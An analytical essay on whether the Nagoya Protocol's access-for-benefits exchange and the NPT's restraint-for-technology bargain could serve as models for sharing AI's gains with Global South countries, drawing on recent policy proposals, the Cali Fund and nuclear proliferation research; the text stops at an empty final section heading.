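# Access and benefit-sharing treaties as models for sharing the benefits of AI

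## What is AI benefit-sharing, and what has been proposed?

In international law, benefit-sharing is a duty or promise to pass part of the gains from a resource or technology to others who have a claim on them. Writers on AI most often have two treaties in mind. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a company or laboratory that wants to work on a plant or microbe from another country agrees to share what it gains with that country. Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and states that have the technology agree to help them get it. Since 2023, researchers, many of them at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), have proposed ways to share the gains from AI with low- and middle-income countries. These countries are collectively called the Global South, and several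 of the proposals use "Global Majority" for roughly the same group.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines AI benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Benefit-sharing in this sense is deliberate, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise separates benefits that somebody sets out to distribute from those that spread passively through markets. A clinic in Nairobi that buys a chatbot subscription at the list price gains from AI, but the purchase is not benefit-sharing.

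### Three grounds for a claim

That definition doesn't explain why a country or person should have a claim. Existing agreements rest on three different grounds, and the choice between them determines who can claim and what they must do to keep the claim.

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a country receives benefits in exchange for the genetic resources it provides. The protocol supplements the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each state's rights over the genetic resources inside its borders. Fair sharing of the benefits from those resources is one of the convention's three objectives (*The Equity Trap*, The Ideas Letter). A country can claim a share only if it contributed something the user needed.

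Under the NPT, the benefit compensates states for restraint. A state qualifies by promising to give something up, and it risks losing the benefit if it breaks that promise. How much the other side offers depends on how much it fears what would happen without the promise.

Other instruments entitle people to a share of benefits, as individuals or as members of mankind, without requiring anything in return. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the 1966 Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights put a similar right into a binding treaty. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the deep seabed beyond national borders the common heritage of mankind, so mining there must benefit all countries, including landlocked ones. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies,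 has ratified neither the Covenant nor the Convention, which limits their usefulness for sharing the benefits of AI.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a much broader moral entitlement. They argue that when a technology is both transformational and beneficial, everyone has a claim to benefit materially from it, including people who had no part in making it. They count a benefit as material only if a person can actually enjoy it, so a free app does not count for someone with no phone signal.

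They give five arguments for this conclusion. The first is based on human rights. People who lack health, food or education have a claim to a technology if it is necessary for securing those goods or is the best feasible way to do so. The second is based on beneficence. If developers can do enormous good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong of them not to. The third concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and access to technology is one of the stronger ways to narrow such gaps. The fourth is that AI companies owe something back because they draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge, on publicly funded education and on the work of miners and teachers around the world. The fifth is that the world economy runs on coercive rules that leave many people poor, and that those who profit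 from it share a duty to put this right.

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh concede that their arguments have limits. The human-rights argument no longer applies once basic needs are met, and they accept that for most ordinary uses AI is not yet necessary to anyone's rights. The argument from beneficence depends on measuring a developer's costs against the size of the gain, and some philosophers hold that the absolute cost always counts. A reader can agree that the lottery of birth is unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to correct it. The argument from contribution does not easily cover small children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They reply that nobody could ever sort contributors from non-contributors, so it is practical to treat everyone as a contributor. That argument is closer to the Nagoya Protocol than to the seabed regime, since it makes the benefit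 a return on something people supplied.

The remaining claim is *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives a real reason to share, which other reasons can outweigh. Inventors may still receive more than everyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject outright only the position that inventors may keep the whole benefit. They do not specify how much should be shared or how. They allow that ordinary market sales could fulfil the duty where prices do not exclude people, but they doubt that markets alone would be enough for AI. This leaves nearly all the hard questions open for anyone drafting an agreement, but it shifts the burden of proof to any state or company that shares nothing.

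### Why access is uneven

The proposals respond to a large gap in access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Computing power is the most unevenly distributed input. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else.

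Skilled people are scarce too, and many emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. Many potential users are also offline. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) cite 2024 International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. These shortages compound one another. Donated chips do little for a country without engineers to run them, and a household without electricity can hardly use a free model.

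### The proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early benefit-sharing proposal. It outlines four possible international bodies, including the Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop frontier systems and spread access to them, especially in societies that the market serves badly. The paper identifies two obstacles. Frontier AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can serve civilian and harmful purposes, so distributing it widely carries risk. Many of the intended recipients also lack the schooling, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of it.

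Ho and colleagues take their precedents for the Collaborative mostly from outside the two treaties. They compare it to Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, and to the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose supply fails. The nuclear comparison is therefore about holding a dangerous material safely. They come close to the NPT's bargain only in a remark they call speculative, where they suggest that an offer of access might draw states into a system of common rules.

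In the Oxford white paper *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) looked for remedies that frontier states could also accept. Frontier states are those that host companies building frontier AI, at present chiefly the United States and China. The paper assessed options for the countries now left out, ranging from building their own models to settling for structured access, which means using a model through a service that the developer controls and can limit or withdraw. To reconcile frontier states and excluded countries, it proposed aligning their interests, building institutions in which the excluded countries take part, and giving assurances about safety.

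Their near-term recommendations are modest: better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. A government could begin most of this without a treaty. But the larger trade they have in mind, wider access in return for assurance against misuse, resembles the one in the NPT.

The 2025 GovAI report by Dennis and colleagues is the most detailed treatment of what sharing would involve. They identify three motives for it. Some advocates want faster growth and development in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. Frontier states have geopolitical aims: to win partners and markets, to get other countries to adopt safety standards, or to make losing a race for AI less damaging and so reduce the temptation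 to race recklessly.

The motives for benefit-sharing can conflict. A country that comes to depend on American models may grow faster but have less control over its own affairs, and a US strategist might see that dependence as an advantage of the scheme.

Dennis and colleagues then distinguish three things that could be shared. The first is the resources for developing AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. For example, several states could pool computing power, much as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, and give developers from poorer countries time on the machines. Of the three options, this one gives recipients the most self-determination, because they decide what to build. It also spreads the means of building dangerous systems, which is one reason frontier states guard their chips closely.

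Sharing access to finished systems is easier. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription was at least a fifth of average income per person in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in these countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for some products. Recipients would avoid the expense of developing a model, and developers would gain users.

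The difficulty is choosing a form of access. Recipients can freely adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Structured access, in which the provider controls how the model is used, limits misuse but lets the provider cut recipients off. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, describes present access as "fragile and reversible" for this reason and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses.

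The remaining option is to share money. A public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so that the fund would grow with the industry whose effects it was meant to cushion. Cash is the most flexible benefit, because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. But it is hard to arrange across borders, and Clare, Manning and Dennis add in their summary of the report that it may do little for countries that want to help develop the technology. A government could receive large payments every year and still lack engineers, data centres and influence over AI.

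Dennis and colleagues make little use of the treaties in their report. They present Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear help abroad, as a model for a "grand bargain" in which states would get AI benefits if they joined safety agreements. They mention the IAEA's technical cooperation as a precedent for training people. They treat the NPT as a warning, since its restrictions created a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states that has grown more contentious with time. They do not discuss the Nagoya Protocol, although one of their smaller suggestions, a public trust that would license data to AI developers in return for a percentage of the revenue, follows its logic closely.

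Michel Justen's post *Sharing the AI Windfall* had already treated benefit-sharing primarily as an exchange in August 2024. It argues from American interests that the United States could offer money, or monitored use of private models, to states that join a coalition on safe AI development. These offers would compensate states for restraint, and the post uses very little moral language to justify them. It also distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though the line between them is admittedly blurry.

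*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is one of the few proposals to name the Nagoya Protocol. It proposes four institutions: domestic regulation of frontier AI, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI together. A footnote about sharing beyond the partnership's members cites the protocol as an example of a deal in which the Global South receives benefits in exchange for its genetic resources. The footnote also gives a purely moral reason for sharing AI more widely, which is that everyone should gain from such a powerful technology. The two reasons lead to different agreements, because one based on exchange would require a country to have something to trade.

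At the end of 2025, Oxford researchers tried to combine these ideas in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also covers the prerequisites that Global Majority states must meet before they are ready to benefit. Including non-proliferation in the definition makes benefit-sharing more like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Sharing that spreads dangerous capabilities would not count as benefit-sharing under this definition, but would count as a risky form of it under GovAI's.

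More concrete mechanisms came out of a workshop at the Oxford Martin School in September 2025, whose participants also contributed to the framework. In *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put a selection of them to the hosts of the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026:

- a public AI infrastructure offering datasets, open-weight models and computing credits to partner countries, on the pattern of India's public digital payment system;
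- a review, led by Global Majority countries, of the good and harm that AI systems do there after release;
- patent pools and more flexible licences, which in global health helped to widen access to medicines;
- coalitions of countries that share a particular need, such as cloud computing or training, whatever bloc they belong to.

The Initiative takes its precedents from Indian payments and medicine patents, not from the Nagoya Protocol or the NPT, though its proposed licensing rules would protect traditional knowledge, which is also a concern of the Nagoya Protocol. It appeals to the right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, an entitlement that doesn't depend on giving anything in exchange. Its list is also easier to start on than a treaty, because India or any other willing host could set up the infrastructure and invite partners one at a time. But because joining would be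 voluntary, it would not bind anyone who stayed out, including frontier states.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) draws on trade law instead. It combines "controlled" international flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications with the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Those provisions oblige developed members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries. Each developed member chooses its own incentives, and the provisions give the least-developed countries no right to any particular technology.

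## Can the Nagoya Protocol's exchange of access for benefits work for AI?

Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the Nagoya Protocol is a deal. Countries have bargaining power under it because they can refuse access. A similar AI agreement would require the Global South to have something that AI companies want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

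### One plant under the protocol

Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a shrub in Madagascar because villagers there put its resin on burns. The legal starting point is Madagascar's sovereignty over the shrub, set out in the preamble to the *Nagoya Protocol*, published in Britain by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2025). Under Article 6, the company needs Madagascar's prior informed consent before it takes the shrub for research, unless Madagascar has waived that requirement. If national law gives the villagers the right to grant access to the shrub, the government must also aim to secure their consent. Article 7 applies a similar rule to their knowledge of the resin.

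The company and the provider then negotiate a contract, which the protocol calls mutually agreed terms. The terms must be in writing and may cover patents, the transfer of samples to third parties and what happens if a university project later becomes a commercial one. Benefits can be monetary, such as an upfront fee or a royalty, or non-monetary, such as training and joint research. Article 5 requires the sharing to be fair and equitable but sets no rate, so a government with few experienced lawyers may get a poor deal. This is one reason Article 22 commits the protocol's members to help poorer members learn to negotiate.

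Once Madagascar has agreed, it issues a permit and registers it with an online clearing-house. Under Article 17, the registered permit becomes an internationally recognised certificate of compliance. The certificate names the provider, recipient and resource, and confirms that the provider consented and that the two sides agreed terms.

The last stage takes place in France. Under Article 15, each party must take measures to ensure that genetic resources used on its territory were obtained with the consent and terms that the providing country's law requires. Article 17 adds checkpoints, which are offices that collect information about the consent and terms at some stage between research and sale. In the European Union, for example, companies must file a declaration when a product reaches its final stage of development.

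Madagascar's officials cannot follow a sample to a laboratory in Lyon, so they depend on the French authorities, who check that consent was given and a contract exists, but not whether the royalties arrive. If the company fails to pay, Madagascar has to bring a case under the contract. Article 18 requires France to make legal recourse available.

### What the exchange has delivered

The protocol took effect in 2014 and has more than 140 parties. Governments have registered several thousand certificates for permits they granted, a large share of them from India. Nobody has a reliable figure for the money paid, because the contracts are often confidential and the certificates need not state a sum. The number of certificates is therefore a poor guide to what providers earn.

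South Africa's rooibos levy is one of the clearest cases of payment. The San and Khoi peoples knew the uses of the rooibos plant long before it became a commercial tea. In 2019, after nine years of talks, the rooibos industry agreed to pay them 1.5% of the price farmers receive for the crop. The first annual payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000). The circumstances were unusually favourable because farmers grow rooibos commercially in only one small region of South Africa, a few processors handle most of the crop, and the government could enforce its own biodiversity law against them. The levy also depended little on the protocol's international mechanisms, since the companies that paid were South African.

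The permits also hinder science. In "When the cure kills", a 2018 letter to the journal *Science*, Prathapan and colleagues argued that national access rules were obstructing research on the species the convention exists to protect. More than 170 researchers from 35 countries signed it. The signatories wanted fewer restrictions, and the letter doesn't measure the delays. Still, the protocol's Article 8 already requires governments to simplify access for non-commercial research, so the complaint suggests that many had not done so. Governments have reason to be cautious, because a sample collected for a university can later end up in a commercial product.

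The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it, so it cannot join the Nagoya Protocol, which is open only to parties to the convention. An American company must still obey Malagasy law when it collects genetic resources in Madagascar, but the US government has no duty under the protocol to run a checkpoint. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

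### How genetic data escaped the exchange

The French company may not need the shrub. If another scientist has sequenced it and posted the result in a public database, the company can download the file and have a laboratory synthesise the gene it wants. Diplomats call such data digital sequence information (DSI). Downloading it requires no permit from Madagascar, so the country can no longer bargain by refusing access. Governments have long disagreed over whether the protocol covers DSI.

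Article 10 partly provided for this problem by requiring the parties to consider a global mechanism for cases in which nobody can grant or obtain consent. They eventually built one for DSI under the parent convention, the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose decision 16/2 of November 2024 created the Cali Fund. Companies in sectors that depend on genetic data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding, pay into the fund without having to trace each product to its genetic source. The money goes to protecting biodiversity and to the communities that look after it.

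The indicative rate is 1% of annual profit or 0.1% of revenue. The two amounts are equal at a profit margin of 10%, so a seed company with $2 billion in sales and $200 million in profit would owe $2 million either way. A company with a higher margin would owe less under the revenue rate, and one making a loss would owe nothing under the profit rate.

Payment is voluntary. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported from Cali that the decision has non-binding elements and an indicative basis for payment. The decision invites governments to encourage contributions through their own laws or policies, but none has passed a law to do so, according to an NGO adviser quoted in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The fund's designers had said it could raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, about twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085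 from three companies (Prozomix, TierraViva AI and E-BIOM). Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

Companies give several reasons for hesitating to pay into the fund. An analyst at the French think-tank IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Companies also want safeguards over how the money is spent, and assurance that paying into the fund will protect them from a second demand under national law. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objects to the mechanism itself, saying that it overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how drug researchers use data. In *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, Sherrington and Healy (2026) report from documents that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Clearer certificates could address the fear of paying twice,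 but they would give a company that rejects the fund's rationale little reason to pay.

The fund's terms were on the agenda when the convention's parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A few days before the meeting ended, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* still listed basic questions for ministers to settle, including whether a company should pay based on its total revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use the data. Counting only those products would be easier to defend as payment for something received, but it would again require the tracing that the pool was meant to avoid.

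Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. The president's draft decision on genetic data, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the indicative rate and left payment voluntary. It proposed a working group to develop the mechanism further, a study of charges based on products and services, and interim certificates for companies that pay. It would also allow payouts before the parties adopt a permanent formula in 2028, but only if the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected when the conference opened. Half of any early payout would go to developing countries, mostly according to an index of their biodiversity, and half to indigenous peoples and local communities. Unless the final text differs sharply from this draft, the parties in Yerevan refined the rules for distributing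 money that the fund has not yet raised.

Voluntary payments for the use of resources have so far raised almost nothing compared with the conventional aid raised at the same meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding, including $560 million connected with the Global Environment Facility, which governments finance. Such aid, however, depends on what donors choose to give, and they don't owe it for using anyone's resources.

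### The pandemic annex

Governments are trying a firmer version of this exchange for dangerous pathogens. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, provides for a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Article 4 of the Nagoya Protocol leaves room for such a system by letting a specialised agreement replace the Protocol's rules for the resources that the agreement covers.

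The 2025 text left the details to an annex, first targeted for completion in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement's design improves on the Cali Fund because manufacturers that join would sign binding contracts, and because it fixes the main benefit in advance, so countries would not have to bargain during an outbreak. Countries also have a strong position because a vaccine maker needs the new strain quickly and cannot use an old sample instead, whereas few kinds of AI training data are needed so urgently.

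### Is training data a genetic resource?

The case for applying the Nagoya Protocol's approach to AI starts with a similar history. Botanists took plants from colonies to European collections, and companies later sold products derived from them. AI developers have copied text, images and recordings from around the world, mostly without asking, and now sell the resulting models back to the people who made that material. Some critics have called the systems "large looting models". In both cases, the raw material is cheap where it originates, and most of the profit arises where companies have laboratories or computing power. Copyright offers limited help because much of the valuable material, such as a language or a body of oral knowledge, belongs to a community and has no single author.

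Some communities have tried to secure consent and terms for themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud for a speech-recognition project and collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and releases its data under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Users must ask permission, and their use must benefit Māori. This amounts to prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms without a treaty. African legal scholars have designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, which lets users in developing countries use a dataset freely but requires users elsewhere to agree to give something back.

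These licences work as long as the community controls the only good source of the data. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. That audio included more than 1,300 hours of Māori, several times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's recordings, so the licence gave Te Hiku no say over the model. A licence binds only those who accept it, and California has no checkpoint where developers must disclose the source of their recordings.

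Data that developers have already copied presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. A country that can stop issuing plant permits has no similar way to recall text from a company's servers. The European Union's rules implementing the protocol apply only to resources that users obtained after the protocol took effect in 2014, which leaves out the colonial-era collections in European museums and botanic gardens. If an AI agreement followed that precedent, authors would receive nothing for the text that companies used to build today's models.

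Tracing is harder for AI than for plants. A chemist can often show which species a compound came from. Training blends billions of documents into one set of numbers, and although researchers can estimate how much a document influenced a given answer, the estimates are rough and take a lot of computation for large models. A pool avoids this problem but needs a rule for dividing the money, and dividing it by volume of text would be unfair to small languages. Suppose a developer pays $10 million into such a pool for a model trained on ten trillion words. If a small language supplied 100 million of those words, its speakers would receive $100, even though their text might be the only reason the model can use the language. A fairer rule would have to pay for scarcity or need, as the Yerevan draft does by weighting payments towards countries with more biodiversity and lower incomes.

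Even when the data is new, a country has less bargaining power if developers can get similar data elsewhere. Swahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania and several neighbouring countries, so a developer that finds Kenya's terms too expensive can collect recordings in another country. Plants that grow in several countries create the same problem, and under Article 11 of the protocol, those countries need only "endeavour to cooperate". The countries could agree on a common price, but each would gain by undercutting it.

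It is also not settled who should be paid. States have sovereign rights over natural resources under international law, but a government does not own its citizens' conversations. If it could sell access to them, the money might never reach the people who spoke, and a ministry with power over what leaves the country could also use it to censor. Community licences avoid this danger by leaving the decision with the speakers. The protocol partly addresses it through provisions on indigenous and local communities, but these depend on what national law recognises. The CBD Alliance, a civil-society network, warned in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (Forest & Finance, 2026) that even the mechanism for genetic data could become another route for extraction unless communities have a real say in how others use the data.

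Health records fit the Nagoya model better than public text does, because the exchange requires a provider who can refuse access. A hospital network in India or Nigeria may hold thousands of scans of diseases that American hospitals seldom see. The scans are not on the open web and privacy law already restricts their release, so a developer may have to ask for them. A hospital could let the developer train a model on the hospital's own computers, so that the scans never leave, in return for free use of the resulting diagnostic tool. Patients would have to agree, and the exchange would cover only one medical product, which is far less than a share in AI's overall gains.

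### What else the Global South can offer

Minerals give countries only limited power to bargain for access to AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Chile is the largest producer of copper. Both metals have many uses outside AI, and companies already buy them at market prices. A government that restricted exports to gain access to AI would hurt carmakers and builders as well as data centres, and would lose revenue while it waited for a deal. Minerals could help a large producer bargain for investment or computing power, but most countries in the Global South have no comparable share of any market.

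Access to customers is more promising. Wiaterek and Snoeij look for countries whose markets and place in the AI supply chain could let them demand benefits for the Global Majority. Their main example is India, which they described in April 2025 as the largest open market for technology companies, the second-largest market for OpenAI and an important source of growth for Google. They suggest that India might ask for access to frontier models and the means to develop such models domestically. Unlike data, which companies can copy once and keep, access to a market can be withdrawn later. If India withdrew a developer's permission to operate, the developer would lose customers even if it had already trained its model.

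Wiaterek and Snoeij are cautious about how far this power extends and call for more research into what bargaining power Global Majority states have. They point out that countries have usually failed to obtain benefits, such as pandemic products, in return for their genetic resources. Governments treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and companies see little profit in poorer markets. Rivalry between the United States and China may give countries two suppliers to choose from, but Wiaterek and Snoeij fear it will make them dependent on one or the other.

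Withholding a market also hurts the country that does it. If India blocked a model, its own students and businesses would lose a useful tool, whereas a country that refuses a plant permit gives up little in the short run. India is large enough to make such a threat credible, but smaller states such as Malawi would have to negotiate as a bloc. Wiaterek and Snoeij identify regional alliances as a subject for further study. Even with a bloc, India might use its leverage to win terms for Indian companies and leave nothing for Malawi. The countries with the fewest customers and the least data are often those that most need help.

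## Can the NPT's exchange of restraint for peaceful technology work for AI?

A country with few customers and little valuable data can still promise not to build something. The NPT offers states help with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Several AI proposals would similarly offer chips or models to states that accept safety rules.

### The terms of the bargain

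The exchange is older than the NPT. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly an international agency to put nuclear material to peaceful use. The American programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, gave dozens of countries research reactors and training. The IAEA opened in 1957 to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose.

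The NPT of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Article I bars them from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II commits all other members not to acquire such weapons. Article III places these other members' nuclear material under safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

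In return, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as states exercise it in line with Articles I and II. All parties agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI adds a duty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Under the NPT, inspectors check that non-nuclear states account for their uranium, but nobody checks whether those states receive the peaceful technology offered in exchange. Article IV sets no sum, price or deadline for sharing it, so a state that receives very little would find it hard to show that anyone had broken the treaty.

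### What the IAEA supplies

Most of the IAEA's technical cooperation concerns medicine, farming and water. The agency trains radiotherapy staff, helps farmers control pests by releasing sterilised insects, and teaches hydrologists to trace groundwater with isotopes. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set a target of €98 million for the year. The programme serves about 150 countries and territories, an average of roughly €650,000 each, which is too little to buy much hospital equipment.

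Contributions to the fund are voluntary, whereas safeguards draw mainly on the regular budget, which members must pay into. By the end of October 2025 the fund had received €70.6 million, or 72.1% of its target, according to AllMind's summary of an IAEA report. The agency was proposing 452 projects for 2026 and 2027. Members were also late with their compulsory payments, owing about €135 million.

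A state can receive this help without giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons, receives technical cooperation because it belongs to the IAEA. States whose nuclear programmes alarm others can also obtain far more than states that never considered a bomb. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors, worth several billion dollars, for North Korea if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed before the reactors were complete, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

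### How well the bargain has held

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT is only part of the reason, because Germany and Japan rely on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building a bomb. But most countries have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, which is a better record than the Nagoya Protocol has on payment.

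The first major failure of peaceful nuclear assistance involved India, which had refused to join the treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common limits on exports, especially of equipment that could make bomb material. Many developing countries objected that the suppliers were narrowing the rights that Article IV had promised them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main safeguards rule, so India gained access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

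Enrichment is the hardest case, and Article IV does not mention it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Enriching uranium to 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

Iran argues that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. The United States has long answered that the right depends on good conduct. A US statement in *NPT Article IV* (New Paradigms Forum) makes the benefits conditional on a state meeting its non-proliferation duties, and adds that Article I forbids suppliers to assist a weapons programme. Iran and six world powers temporarily settled the dispute in 2015 with a deal that capped enrichment at 3.67%. President Trump left the deal in 2018 although Iran was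 complying with it (Arms Control Association, *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026), and Iran later enriched uranium to nearly 60%. By December 2025, the US position was that there could be no enrichment in Iran at all, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported from an exchange at the Security Council.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a second war in February 2026. A memorandum in June 2026 provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but left enrichment to later talks. In July, the UN's political affairs chief told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge at every declared Iranian site and did not expect to restore it (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). This means the agency can no longer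 reconstruct what happened to the material and equipment it used to track.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. On 5 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the NPT permitted civilian enrichment up to 3.75%, but The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* pointed out that the treaty sets no such limit. A day later, Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a 3% ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Iran's foreign minister says the treaty has failed to protect the country, and its parliament is considering a bill to leave it.

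The treaty's five-yearly Review Conference also failed over this dispute in May 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies delegates' failure to agree on a paragraph about Iran as the primary cause. It was the third conference in a row to end without an agreed text. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The treaty's obligations remain in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well they are meeting them.

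### Does civilian help spread weapons?

If peaceful nuclear assistance makes weapons programmes more likely, it defeats the purpose of the NPT's bargain. Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether it does in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists and supplying research reactors raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident that it would succeed.

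Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They found that countries receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel and spent waste, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, which is supposed to keep its help peaceful, but it is no reason to end unrelated aid such as equipment for cancer clinics.

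Neither study could assign assistance at random. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a motive to ask for civilian help, so some of the correlation may reflect what recipients already intended. Both studies control for observable differences such as wealth and rivalry, but a secret intention is difficult to control for.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. Miller finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000. He accepts that reactors add technical capacity, but finds that they also attract foreign scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. A government that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose if inspectors catch it cheating.

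Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because Miller studied power programmes and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, many of which never led to a power station. Research reactors and training give a recipient knowledge that it keeps, while a power station makes it depend on foreign suppliers for decades. For AI, the evidence favours offering services that need continued supply over teaching countries to train frontier models. But this would give recipients less of the technological independence that many of them want.

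### Three designs for AI

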